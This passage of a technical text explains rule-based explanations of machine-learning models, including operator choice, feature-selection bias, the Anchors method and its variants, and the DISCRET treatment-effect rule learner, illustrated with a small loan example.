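| 85 | income ≤ 85 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 4/6 |

No income condition improves the partial rule's precision of 4/6. The only lower bound is 22, which everyone meets. The cut at 43 is the closest to the one the rule needs, but it allows only the condition "income ≤ 43", which excludes three approved applicants and keeps both declined ones. A reader would conclude from this condition that a low income helped applicant 4, when the opposite is true.

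A global learner with the same cuts could choose "income ≥ 43" instead. That rule would leave the decision about applicant 4 unexplained, which seems better than giving a misleading explanation.

If debt also has four evenly spaced cuts (10, 26.7, 43.3 and 60), every condition that is true of applicant 4 is also true of applicants 1 and 3, whom the model declined. Even a better search could not then find a rule that covers applicant 4 with a precision above 4/6. Adding thresholds can fix this, and the case's own value is an obvious candidate. The rule "debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 41" covers exactly the four approved applicants. But "income ≤ 41" is also true of applicant 4, so a method that uses the case's own value as a threshold has to score both operators again.

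### Sets, exclusions and intervals

The available operators also affect how long a rule must be. The table shows the number of possible conditions on one feature with ten categories or ten thresholds.

| Type of condition | Example | Number possible |
|---|---|---|
| One category | job = salaried | 10 |
| Every category but one | job ≠ self-employed | 10 |
| A set of categories | job is salaried or retired | 1,022 |
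| One-sided comparison | income ≥ 38 | 20 |
| Two-sided interval | credit score from 649 to 699 | 45 |

An equality test is the easiest to read, but it can be far too narrow. Suppose applicants give 20 equally common purposes for their loans, and a model declines only loans for holidays. For someone who wants a car, "purpose = car" and "purpose ≠ holiday" both have perfect precision, but the equality test covers 5 percent of applicants and the exclusion covers 95 percent. Wu and colleagues' general format for rules includes exclusions, but DISCRET never produces one because it always tests for equality with the case's own category.

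Sets of categories are more flexible. In *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022) count 2^N − 2 possible set conditions for N categories and warn that so many options encourage overfitting. Some software instead numbers the categories in an arbitrary order and applies a threshold to the numbers. A condition such as "job code ≤ 7" still selects a set of categories, but the reader has to look up which ones.

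A learner doesn't have to score every set. Mampaey, Nijssen and colleagues, in *Efficient Algorithms for Finding Richer Subgroup Descriptions in Numeric and Nominal Data*, sort the categories by their ratio of positives to negatives and add them to the set one at a time. For many common scores, including information gain, one of the sets along the way is the best of all. Their method is even simpler for weighted relative accuracy, which is

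coverage × (precision − overall share of positives)

The combined score of two groups that don't overlap is the sum of their scores, so the best set contains every category whose share of positives is at least the overall share. Sets can overfit because, even if the feature is irrelevant, roughly half its categories may exceed the overall share by chance, and the rule will list them all.

An interval normally takes two steps, one for each bound, and a greedy learner adds the first bound only if it scores well alone. Mampaey and colleagues find both bounds at once. For weighted relative accuracy, they move the upper bound through the sorted values and keep only the best lower bound so far. A lower bound that scores better than another still does so after the upper bound moves, because both intervals gain the same cases. The search time grows in proportion to the number of cases and thresholds.

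They tested these conditions by searching for groups described by at most three conditions. Allowing both intervals and sets raised the average weighted relative accuracy of the ten best groups by 8 percent on census data and 20 percent on contraceptive choice data. Sets alone raised it by 19 percent on mushroom data, which has no numeric features. Some of the improvement comes from longer descriptions, since three intervals contain six bounds. On the census data, however, three of the four scores they tried were higher with intervals alone than with intervals and sets together. They attribute this to the greedy search.

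The loan table shows a different risk. A learner that allows intervals would choose "debt from 17.5 to 40" at the first step, because it covers exactly the four approved applicants and has a FOIL gain of 5.29, compared with 2.95 for "debt ≤ 40". The rule would then be complete, with an odd minimum debt and no condition on income. It is shorter than "debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38" and fits the ten rows equally well, but it's probably a worse explanation.

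Treating ranges as categories limits a rule in another way. Meeng and Knobbe (2020) point out in *For real* that if a method divides a feature into B ranges with equal amounts of data and tests for one of them, no condition can cover much more than 1/B of the data. The method also ignores the order of the ranges, so it treats "high" as different from "medium" but not as greater. For example, when debt is split into quartiles, approved applicant 4 shares a range with declined applicants 1 and 3 and with no other approved applicant. Testing for a single exact value is the extreme case and usually produces tiny, uninformative groups.

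Meeng and Knobbe compared ways of handling numeric features in 17,020 experiments and concluded that one-sided comparisons, with thresholds recomputed during the search, are often best. One-sided comparisons also seem the best default for explanations, because a condition like "income ≥ 38" is easy to read and a rule that needs an interval can add the other bound as a separate condition.

### Why features with many values look too good

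Searching over values also distorts the choice of feature, because a feature with more values has more chances to look useful. Quinlan analysed this problem in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), after a group working on a medical task found that information gain ranked the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, above features that specialists considered more relevant.

If a tree makes a separate branch for each category, splitting one category into two raises the gain, unless both new categories have the same mix of classes, in which case the gain stays the same. An identifier column is the extreme case. Splitting the loan table by applicant number gives ten branches with one applicant each. Every branch is pure, so the gain is the highest possible, although the applicant number doesn't help predict the class of new applicants.

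Quinlan's correction, the gain ratio, divides the gain by the information in the split itself:

Split information = −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of cases in branch i. Splitting the cases into many small branches makes this number large.

| Feature | Branches | Gain | Split information | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant number | 10 | 0.971 | 3.32 | 0.29 |
| Debt, cut at 40 | 2 | 0.420 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
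| Income, cut at 38 | 2 | 0.281 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Job | 2 | 0.006 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The applicant number has the highest information gain, while debt has the highest gain ratio. But a feature can have a high gain ratio only because its split information is tiny, so Quinlan considers only features whose gain is at least average. Debt barely qualifies, with a gain of 0.4200 against an average of 0.4195, because the identifier raises the average. If the table had a second identifier, such as an account number, the average would rise to 0.53. Debt would then be excluded, and an identifier would have the highest gain ratio among the remaining features.

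In *Bias in Information-Based Measures in Decision Tree Induction*, White and Liu (1994) found in simulations that the gain ratio still favours features with many values. They prefer measures based on the chi-square distribution, which adjust for the number of values. However, Quinlan cites a warning by Hart that the chi-square test is valid only if the expected count of each class at each value is above four. For the applicant numbers, the expected count of approvals at each value is 0.4.

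Rule learners are partly protected against identifiers because they add one category at a time. "Applicant number = 9" covers a single case, so its FOIL gain is only 1.32, less than half that of "debt ≤ 40". A local method that scored rules by precision on the table would be more vulnerable, because the identifier of the case being explained is always an available category. "Applicant number = 4" has perfect precision but explains nothing. The simplest solution is to remove identifiers before the search.

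### Charging for the choice of threshold

Numeric features have a similar advantage even when every test has just two branches, because a learner can pick the best of many thresholds. Quinlan, in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* (1996), corrected for this by charging for the information needed to name the threshold. If a feature has N distinct values among |D| cases, there are N − 1 possible thresholds, and the gain falls by

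log₂(N − 1) / |D|

For income and debt in the loan table, this penalty is (log₂ 9) / 10, or 0.32. Subtracting it rules out income at the first step and leaves debt with a gain of 0.10. Income qualifies once the rule contains "debt ≤ 40", as it does under Fayyad and Irani's test, which includes a similar term.

Quinlan's new version of the tree learner C4.5 first picks each feature's threshold by plain gain, then compares the features by gain ratio after subtracting the penalty. If it also used gain ratio to pick the threshold, the penalty would lower the scores of even splits least and could shift the threshold towards the middle for no good reason.

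On 20 datasets, the new version's error rate was 4 percent lower on average than the old one's, and its trees were 12 percent smaller. Quinlan then added ten random numeric features and ten random categorical ones to each dataset. With these features added, the new version's error was 10 percent lower than the old one's and its trees were 34 percent smaller, which suggests that the old version had often split on noise. The penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement, since picking thresholds by gain instead of gain ratio, with no other change, left average error and tree size the same.

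Quinlan suggests that the same argument applies to sets of categories. Twenty categories can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, so specifying one split would take about 19 bits, compared with about 3 bits for one of nine thresholds.

Choosing the feature and its value separately removes the advantage of having many values only if the feature's score doesn't depend on its best value. C4.5 finds each feature's best threshold before it compares the features, so it still needs the penalty for having many values. DISCRET's network scores the features before it considers any threshold, so a feature with 1,000 values gets one score, just like a feature with two. But the network can select a feature that has no suitable threshold for the case, such as income for applicant 4.

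## Building a rule around one prediction by querying the model: Anchors

A rule builder that uses only recorded cases is limited, because a narrow rule may cover only one or two of them. Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this limit by generating new cases and running the model on them. It explains one prediction at a time, works with any model it can query, and doesn't require a trained explainer.

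For a case x, Anchors looks for a rule A that covers x and has the largest possible coverage, subject to

P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where τ is the precision target and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong about it. A rule's precision is a fixed number, but Anchors can only estimate it from a sample, so the probability refers to the luck of the sample. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05.

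### A search on the loan model

Suppose the lender's model is the three-leaf tree that approves people with debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38. We want to explain why it approved applicant 4, who is salaried and has an income of 41 and a debt of 20. Anchors divides each numeric feature into ranges and considers only the range or category that contains the applicant's value. If income is cut only at 38 and debt only at 40, the possible first conditions are "debt ≤ 40", "income ≥ 38" and "job = salaried".

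To test a condition, Anchors generates altered cases that satisfy it. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features named in the rule and take all the other values from one random row of a validation dataset. An altered case for "debt ≤ 40" might combine a debt of 20 with the income and job of applicant 8. The model declined applicant 8, but it approves the altered case because the income is 63 and the debt is now low.

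If the ten applicants serve as the validation data, "debt ≤ 40" has a precision of 0.7, because seven of them have an income of at least 38. "Income ≥ 38" has a precision of 0.6, and "job = salaried", which the model does not use, has 0.4. Anchors would choose the debt condition and extend it with each of the other two, and "debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38" would have a precision of 1.

### Deciding how many queries each rule needs

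Anchors has to estimate these precisions by querying the model, and each query takes time. It therefore calculates a lower and an upper bound on each rule's precision and makes further queries where the bounds are too wide to choose between rules.

The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a true rate q fits an observed rate p:

d(p, q) = p · ln( p/q ) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

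In the simplest version, the bounds after n queries are the lowest and highest values of q for which n · d(p, q) is at most ln(1/δ). With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0.

Suppose the model gives the original prediction for 99 of 100 altered cases. For q = 0.95, the formula gives 100 · d(0.99, 0.95) = 2.5. This is below the limit, so a true precision of 0.95 or slightly less is still plausible. The lower bound is 0.944, so Anchors can't accept the rule yet. If the model gives the original prediction for 198 of 200 cases, the observed rate is the same, but the lower bound rises to 0.962 and the rule passes. Even a rule with no exceptions needs 59 queries, because 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05. Rules with a precision close to the target need the most queries. If the model gives the original prediction for 95.5 percent of cases, confirming that the precision is above 95 percent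 takes about 11,000 queries.

Anchors chooses between candidate conditions using KL-LUCB, an algorithm for multi-armed bandit problems, where the task is to find the best of several options when each trial gives only a noisy result. For example, it might test each of the three first conditions on 20 altered cases.

| Condition | Approved | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt ≤ 40 | 14 of 20 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
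| income ≥ 38 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| job = salaried | 8 of 20 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

KL-LUCB takes the condition with the best average, which is debt, and the rival with the highest upper bound, which is income. It draws one more altered case for each, updates the bounds and repeats. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.1. If the approval rates stayed the same, this would take about 140 queries each for debt and income. The job condition would need no more than its first 20, because its upper bound of 0.67 would remain below income's. (The real algorithm uses wider bounds, since it compares several rules and checks them repeatedly, so it needs more queries.)

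The chosen condition's precision is within ε of the best condition's with probability at least 1 − δ. A tolerance of ε = 0.1 is fairly loose, since Anchors may choose a condition 10 percentage points less precise than the best one.

### From one step to a finished anchor

Ribeiro and colleagues first describe a greedy version, which extends only the most precise rule and stops at the first one that meets the target. It tends to find short rules, but it can't undo a bad choice and doesn't take coverage into account. They recommend a beam search that keeps ten partial rules. Whenever a rule's lower bound exceeds τ, Anchors compares it with the best finished rule so far and keeps the one with the higher coverage. It also discards any partial rule whose coverage is no higher than the best finished rule's, because adding conditions can't raise coverage.

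The search always ends because a rule that includes every feature of the case is a valid but useless anchor. The guarantee applies to the precision of the final rule and the choice of conditions at each step, but not to maximum coverage, since the beam search may discard a partial rule that would have led to a broader one.

Ranking partial rules by precision is safer here than in a fixed table, because Anchors can generate as many cases for a narrow rule as for a broad one. The ranking still places a narrow condition above a broad one that is slightly less precise. The exclusive-or problem also remains, because more sampling cannot distinguish between first conditions that have the same precision. Anchors may then start with irrelevant conditions, and it has no pruning step to remove them later.

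Predictions near the model's decision boundary produce long anchors. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a man a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor includes nine of his twelve features, among them that he is male, married and a husband. It is accurate, but a reader learns little from it except that almost any change would alter the prediction.

### The original evaluation

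Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME, which explains a prediction by a weighted sum of features. They tested both on three kinds of model and three tables of data, covering income, reoffending and loans. The anchors predicted the model's output correctly in 93.4 to 99.7 percent of the test cases they covered. LIME's explanations, applied to every test case, were right 65.7 to 81.0 percent of the time. But the average anchor covered only 1.1 to 28.6 percent of the test data. Showing users several anchors, chosen to cover as many cases as possible, raises coverage. For one model of reoffending, a single anchor covered 4.8 percent of cases on average, while ten anchors chosen this way covered about 50 percent.

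They also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what a model would do, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After one explanation of the income model, students with an anchor were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68 percent of the time for students with LIME. But students with an anchor made predictions on only 43 percent of the questions, compared with 89 percent for LIME. The two methods tied at about 98 percent accuracy on reoffending, and after two explanations of the income model LIME was slightly ahead, at 90 percent against 87. Anchors were quicker to use throughout. The study was small, but it gives some support to the claim that people can tell more easily when a rule applies than when a weighted sum does.

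### Reusing earlier rules to save queries

Querying a large model thousands of times for one explanation can take minutes. Yu and colleagues designed MAnchors to reduce this time by starting from rules it found for earlier cases.

Each time MAnchors explains a case from scratch, it also stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8. Such rules are short and broad, so they are more likely than finished anchors to suit another case. For a new case, MAnchors finds the most similar stored case. If it is similar enough, MAnchors adapts the stored rule by replacing each condition with the closest match in the new case. For example, a rule requiring the word "best" in a film review could become a rule requiring "nice" in a sentence about a helpful person. MAnchors then adds conditions in the usual way until the rule reaches the precision target.

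| Model and task | Anchors, seconds per case | MAnchors, seconds per case | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, income | 8.51 | 4.02 | 54% |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 | 0.12 | 51% |
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Random forest, sentiment | 32.1 | 18.9 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, sentiment | 513 | 59 | 87% |
| YOLOv8, images | 61 | 32 | 47% |

The largest speedup, 8.74 times, was for Llama 3 8B, a language model that is slow to query. The other speedups in the table were between 1.69 and 2.11 times. With another language model, Gemma-2-2B, MAnchors was 4.56 times as fast on one set of texts and 2.91 times as fast on another.

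The rules became slightly worse. For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, because a poorly matched starting rule adds conditions the new case doesn't need. The matching looks especially doubtful for tables. Yu and colleagues define the distance between two numeric values as the difference between them, even when they belong to different features. A stored condition on an income of 41 could therefore turn into a condition on a debt of 42. A short round of sampling removes conditions that contribute little, which should catch some of these errors. Reuse also makes an explanation depend partly on which cases the system explained before.

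Yu and colleagues ran these tests at a low confidence level, δ = 0.6, which they describe as the default for Anchors. By their definition, a rule then has to meet the precision target with a probability of only 40 percent. Under the simple bound above, ten agreements in a row would be enough, compared with 59 at δ = 0.05. MAnchors is probably faster at stricter settings too, since it skips whole steps of the search, but the table doesn't show by how much.

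### Anchors that contradict each other

Two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same case. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely because each anchor has high precision. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) tested this by repeating the original setup on the same three datasets in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. They generated anchors for every case in the validation data, took all pairs with different predictions, and used a logic solver to check whether any possible input satisfied both anchors. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that overlapped.

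| Model | Reoffending | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |

Conflicts occurred for every model and dataset. For the neural network on income, there were 3,212 conflicting pairs.

These rates don't measure how often a real person would get contradictory explanations. The solver excluded impossible values of a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, but not impossible combinations of features. A rule about husbands and a rule about women could therefore count as overlapping.

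High precision also limits how many cases a conflict can affect. Suppose two conflicting anchors each cover 10 percent of cases with a precision of 95 percent. Every case they both cover is an exception to at least one of them, because the model gives each case only one prediction. Each rule's exceptions make up 0.5 percent of all cases, so the overlap can contain at most 1 percent. This argument requires both precisions to be measured on the same distribution of cases. Anchors doesn't ensure that for tables, because it changes the sampled rows to fit each rule, so overlaps could be larger in practice.

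Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors are better when the model predicts better, because the most accurate models tended to have the lowest conflict rates. But on the loan data, logistic regression had the second-highest test accuracy, 83.5 percent, and by far the highest conflict rate, while the neural network had the lowest accuracy and the lowest conflict rate. Coverage may explain the conflict rates better, because broad rules have more chances to overlap and logistic regression had the broadest anchors on all three datasets in the original experiments.

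Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting users when they get two conflicting anchors, and perhaps raising the precision target.

### What an imperfect anchor rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They prove that an anchor with a precision below 1 is "uninformative", by their definition, if the model could be a decision tree of any depth.

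A user starts with some background knowledge, such as that the model is a decision tree. The prediction for one case rules out every tree that gives a different prediction for that case, and the explanation may rule out more. Before the explanation, the remaining trees allow a set of possible prediction patterns on any finite random sample of other cases. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out at least one of these patterns.

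Suppose applicant 4 receives the anchor "debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38, then yes" with a precision of exactly 95 percent, and the features are continuous. Take 1,000 other applicants who satisfy the rule, and imagine that the model declines all of them. The proof constructs a tree that does this and still fits the anchor:

1. Draw a tiny box around each of the 1,000 applicants, leaving out applicant 4. Make the boxes so small that together they contain less than 5 percent of the probability inside the rule.
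2. Decline everyone in those boxes.
3. Decline people in some further region within the rule, so that the exceptions add up to exactly 5 percent.
4. Approve everyone else.

The same construction works for any other pattern of approvals and refusals, so the anchor rules out none of them. It also works for any finite number of anchors that don't overlap.

If the precision is exactly 1, the construction fails because the rule allows no exceptions. Perfect anchors are therefore informative even for trees of unlimited depth. But Anchors can't establish this precision by sampling, since no finite number of agreeing samples rules out a very rare exception.

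Limiting a tree's depth also makes anchors informative, because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves and so can't draw a separate box around every case. This guarantee may be weak in practice. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, and the proof uses samples that take up all the leaves. It shows that the anchor excludes some pattern, but not that it excludes many, or any that a user would care about. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

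The theorem shouldn't worry a user who only wants a statement of probability, because it relies on choosing the tree after seeing the sample, whereas a lender's model is already fixed when new applicants arrive. If a fixed model approves 95 percent of the people who satisfy a rule, a random new person who satisfies it has a 95 percent chance of approval. The chance that the model would decline ten such people in a row is about one in ten trillion. The user couldn't have known any of this from the prediction for applicant 4 alone, so the anchor is informative in the ordinary sense of the word. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability to future research.

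Their result does matter to someone who wants certainty about a particular person. Satisfying the rule doesn't prove that the model will approve that person, and the exceptions could be concentrated in one group. If they were all people over 60, the rule would be a poor guide for that age group. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can be useful for finding bugs or exploring data. They see the danger mainly in high-risk uses where people expect reliable conclusions, which seems right.

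### How the altered cases decide which rule wins

In Anchors, a probability of 95 percent refers to a population of altered cases. Changing how Anchors generates these cases can change which rule it selects, even when the model and the case being explained stay the same.

In the loan example, the precision of "debt ≤ 40" is the share of altered cases with an income of at least 38. If the validation data came from a wealthy area where 97 percent of people earned that much, "debt ≤ 40" would be an anchor by itself. If the data came from an area where 97 percent of people had debts of 40 or less but incomes varied, the anchor for applicant 4 would be "income ≥ 38". Each rule leaves out a condition that nearly everyone in its population meets, so a reader who doesn't know the population might conclude that the model ignores that condition.

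A rule's precision also depends on whether the altered cases keep the correlations between features. Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes and low debts, and the other half have low incomes and high debts. Among real applicants, "debt ≤ 40" has a precision of 100 percent. If Anchors fixes a low debt and takes the income from a random row, the precision falls to 50 percent, and the rule needs the income condition as well. The shorter rule from real rows is fine for predicting decisions about people like those in the data. Mixed rows show that the model uses both features, but only because they include people with low incomes and low debts. No such people occur in the data, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary.

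On the three tables in the original evaluation, this mismatch seems to have done little harm on average. The anchors' precision on real test rows was close to or above the 95 percent target, even though the search had used mixed rows. Anchors for some cases could still have been bad despite the good average.

The altered cases are much stranger for text and images. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. When a system answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor was the word "What". The system also answered "dog" to the altered question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" This exposes a weakness, although few users would ask that question. For images, they keep some regions and cover the rest with another picture, which produces beagles underwater or with human bodies. They concede that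 these images are quite unrealistic and that explanations made this way can't be compared across images.

Similar problems affect other explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that feature importance scores have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the distribution of altered cases, and that researchers should report those assumptions. Reports of an anchor's precision and coverage should state them too. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) describes an experiment that tests how the choice of altered cases affects LIME, by keeping one model fixed and comparing explanations from six ways of sampling. One of the six draws a second sample from the same source, which shows how much the explanation changes by chance alone. Anyone relying on an anchor could run a similar test by searching twice with the same kind of altered cases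 and once with another kind, then checking which conditions appear in all three rules.

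## A neural network that picks the feature and then the value

Anchors can query a model as often as necessary, but nobody can query the effect of a treatment on a particular patient. An individual treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with the treatment and their outcome without it. Each person either receives the treatment or doesn't, so we observe only one of the two outcomes.

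DISCRET, which Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, estimates this effect from people who resemble the patient. It builds a rule that the patient satisfies, finds everyone else in a database who satisfies it, and compares those who received the treatment with those who did not. The rule explains the prediction and is also used to produce it, since it selects the people being compared.

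DISCRET builds this rule using neural networks trained on past cases to predict which conditions will retrieve a useful group. A greedy search could not build it by keeping the conditions that best predict the patient's outcome, because nobody knows that outcome yet.

### Choosing one condition

The main test dataset is IHDP, the records of 747 premature infants mentioned earlier. The treatment is a series of home visits by specialists, and the outcome is the infant's later cognitive score. Researchers simulate the outcomes, so they know the true effects.

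Suppose an infant weighed 1.3 kilograms at birth, the mother is 17, and the rule so far is "mother's age ≤ 19". DISCRET adds the next condition as follows.

1. An encoder turns the infant's features into a list of numbers. Wu and colleagues take this encoder from TransTEE, a larger neural network that estimates treatment effects without explaining them. They add a code for each condition in the partial rule, which records its feature, its operator and its threshold rescaled to between 0 and 1.
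2. A feature network reads these numbers and scores every feature. DISCRET takes the feature with the highest score, such as birth weight.
3. A value network reads the same numbers plus a code for birth weight. It gives a probability to each value in a list of evenly spaced weights, and DISCRET takes the most probable one, such as 1.5.
4. The infant's own weight is below 1.5, so the condition is "weight ≤ 1.5".

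For a categorical feature, DISCRET skips the value network and uses the infant's own category. It then adds the new condition to the partial rule and repeats these steps until the rule has K conditions (at most 6). Wu and colleagues also tried explanations with three rules joined by "or", which DISCRET builds by keeping several highly ranked features and values at each step.

The probabilities depend on the infant and the partial rule, so the same feature can get different thresholds in different rules. But the reader sees only the chosen value. If 1.5 had a probability of 0.26 and 2.0 had 0.25, a slight change in the infant's data could produce a different rule, yet the explanation would look just as definite as if 1.5 had a probability of 0.95.

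### Turning the rule into a prediction

DISCRET runs the finished rule as a query on the training data. Suppose it retrieves 12 infants. The five who had home visits have an average score of 9, and the seven who did not have an average of 5. The estimated effect is 9 − 5 = 4. (This difference of averages is the default in the main text of the paper. An appendix instead gives the default as matching each case with similar ones that had the other treatment.)

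Infants with the same rule always get the same estimate, because the rule retrieves the same group, but that estimate can still be wrong. If the five visited infants also had healthier mothers, the difference of 4 would mix the effect of the visits with that of the mothers' health. Like most methods for such data, DISCRET assumes that the recorded features include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, but a short rule holds only a few of those features roughly constant.

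### Why the query blocks ordinary training

Gradient descent can't learn from a database query for the same reason it can't adjust a hard threshold. After a slight change, the rule usually retrieves the same infants and the estimate stays the same, but occasionally it retrieves different ones and the estimate jumps. Taking the top feature from a list has the same problem.

One way around this is to replace the query with something smooth. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) does this for classification with a system called SELOR. Like DISCRET, SELOR builds a rule for one case, one condition at a time, and considers only conditions that are true of the case. But it gives a probability to each whole condition, such as "age < 28", instead of choosing a feature and then a value.

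Before training the rule builder, Lee and colleagues train another network to estimate how many cases a rule covers and what share of them belongs to each class. This network learns from about 10,000 rules sampled from 6.25 trillion possible ones. Gradients can pass through its estimate but not through the choice of a single condition, so SELOR picks one condition and calculates the gradient as if it had used a mixture of all the options, much as FLARE does.

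SELOR classified about as well as the same networks without rules. Its average area under the precision–recall curve was 77.97%, compared with 77.98% for those networks. Training the estimator for the income data took 25 minutes, but each explanation then took 0.015 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for Anchors. For reviews of local businesses, an explanation took 0.055 seconds with SELOR and about 48 minutes with Anchors.

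Nine participants judged 90.7 percent of SELOR's explanations on the income data to be good reasons for the prediction, compared with 52.7 percent of those from Anchors. But the two methods explained different models, so Anchors may have accurately described a model whose predictions had a less sensible basis.

SELOR's main risk is that its estimator can be wrong. Training favours rules that the estimator rates highly, including any whose precision it overestimates. DISCRET avoids this by running the real query and training with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt.

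### Rewarding each condition

The true effect on a training case is unknown, so DISCRET scores a rule by how well it predicts the outcome that did occur. Let y be the case's observed outcome, and let ŷ be the average outcome of the retrieved cases that had the same treatment. The value of the rule is

V = exp( −α · (y − ŷ)² )

where α controls how quickly the value falls as the error grows. V is 1 for a perfect prediction. If the group lacks treated or untreated cases, V is 0.

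The reward for the k-th condition is the rise in V that it causes:

r_k = ( V_k − V_(k−1) ) / γ^(k−1)

Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less in reinforcement learning. Suppose α = 1 and γ = 1, and three conditions reduce the error to 1.0, then 0.5, then 0.2.

| Conditions in the rule | Error | V | Reward for the latest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
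| 2 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

If V starts at 0, the rewards add up to the final value of 0.96. This also holds when γ is below 1, because dividing by γ^(k−1) cancels the discount. A fourth condition that removed every untreated infant would reduce V to 0, so its reward would be −0.96.

The total reward depends only on the finished rule, so the best rule is the same as it would be with a single reward at the end. Rewarding each step should make learning easier, since the networks get some feedback on each condition immediately.

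DISCRET chooses conditions using Q-learning, which estimates the reward for a condition plus all the rewards that could follow from it. Suppose condition A gives V = 0.6, and the best second condition raises this to 0.65. Condition B gives 0.4, but the best second condition raises it to 0.95. A greedy learner, which considers only the immediate reward, would start with A. With γ = 1, the Q-values are 0.65 for A and 0.95 for B, so a well-trained network would start with B.

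In principle, this solves the exclusive-or problem, where no single condition looks useful. But the network can learn the value of B only if it has tried B with the right second condition during training. With 25 features and ten thresholds for each, choosing two conditions on different features at random would find a particular pair about once in 30,000 attempts. Generalising across similar cases and thresholds helps, but the network first needs some successes to generalise from.

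### Keeping the reward on a useful scale

With a fixed α, the reward could easily become useless. If typical errors were around 10 and α were 1, V would be practically 0 for every rule, and no condition would earn a noticeable reward. In each round of training, Wu and colleagues therefore find the training case with the median squared error and set α so that V is 0.5 for that case:

α = ln 2 / (median squared error)

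A median error of 0.5 gives an α of 2.77, and errors of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 then give values of 0.06, 0.50 and 0.90. As the predictions improve, α rises, so the value still separates good rules from average ones.

Early in training, Wu and colleagues also add a bonus equal to the share of the group that had the same treatment as the case. This should steer the networks towards features that influenced who was treated, which could distort the comparison. But the bonus also favours lopsided groups. For a visited infant, a group of 99 visited infants and one unvisited infant gets a bonus of 0.99, even though the average without visits depends on a single infant. They later reduce the weight of this bonus to zero.

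They tested both additions on satellite images from Uganda, where the treatment is economic aid. The average outcome error was 1.662 for the full system, 1.701 without the bonus, and 1.742 without the bonus or the tuning of α. They conclude that both additions are necessary, but the reported spreads are 0.136, 0.161 and 0.151, so the three results overlap heavily. The Uganda data is also poorly suited to this test, since most of its outcomes have the same value. The experiment doesn't test the step-by-step rewards, because all three versions use them.

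### Two scores for one condition

DISCRET calculates the Q-value of a condition as the average of two scores, one from the feature network and one from the value network. Suppose "weight ≤ 1.5" gets 0.6 for the feature and 0.8 for the value, for a Q-value of 0.7. It earns a reward of 0.41. At the next step, the highest feature score is 0.2 and the highest value score is 0.1, which average 0.15. With γ = 1, the target for the Q-value is 0.41 + 0.15 = 0.56, and training adjusts the networks to reduce the squared difference between 0.7 and 0.56. (The scores for the next step come from an older copy of the networks, which keeps the target from moving with every adjustment.)

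Taking the two highest scores separately doesn't always give the best condition.

| Feature | Feature score | Highest value score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Mother's age | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

DISCRET would choose birth weight because its feature score is higher, and would end up with a condition worth 0.40, although the best condition, on the mother's age, is worth 0.50. The training target can be wrong too. The published algorithm averages the maximum score from each network but doesn't specify whether the value network's maximum covers every feature or only the top one. If it covers every feature, the target uses (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, which no condition achieves. If it covers only birth weight, the target uses 0.40, which is too low.

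More training won't necessarily fix this. If we add 0.2 to the feature score for birth weight and subtract 0.2 from the score of each of its thresholds, the Q-value of every condition stays the same, but the network may rank a different feature first. Fitting the averages therefore doesn't ensure that the feature network ranks features by their best available conditions.

A simple remedy would be to run the value network for every feature and compare the averages. With 25 features and ten values each, there are 250 numbers to compare, which is trivial for a computer. With thousands of features, DISCRET could do this for only the top few.

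### How accurate the predictions are

Wu and colleagues compared DISCRET with other interpretable methods and with TransTEE on tabular, text and image data. The table gives test errors, so lower is better, and each dataset has its own scale. The tree-based methods had about the same complexity as DISCRET's rules.

| Dataset | DISCRET | Best other interpretable method | TransTEE | TransTEE combined with DISCRET |
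|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.150 | 0.240 (causal forest) | 0.138 | 0.120 |
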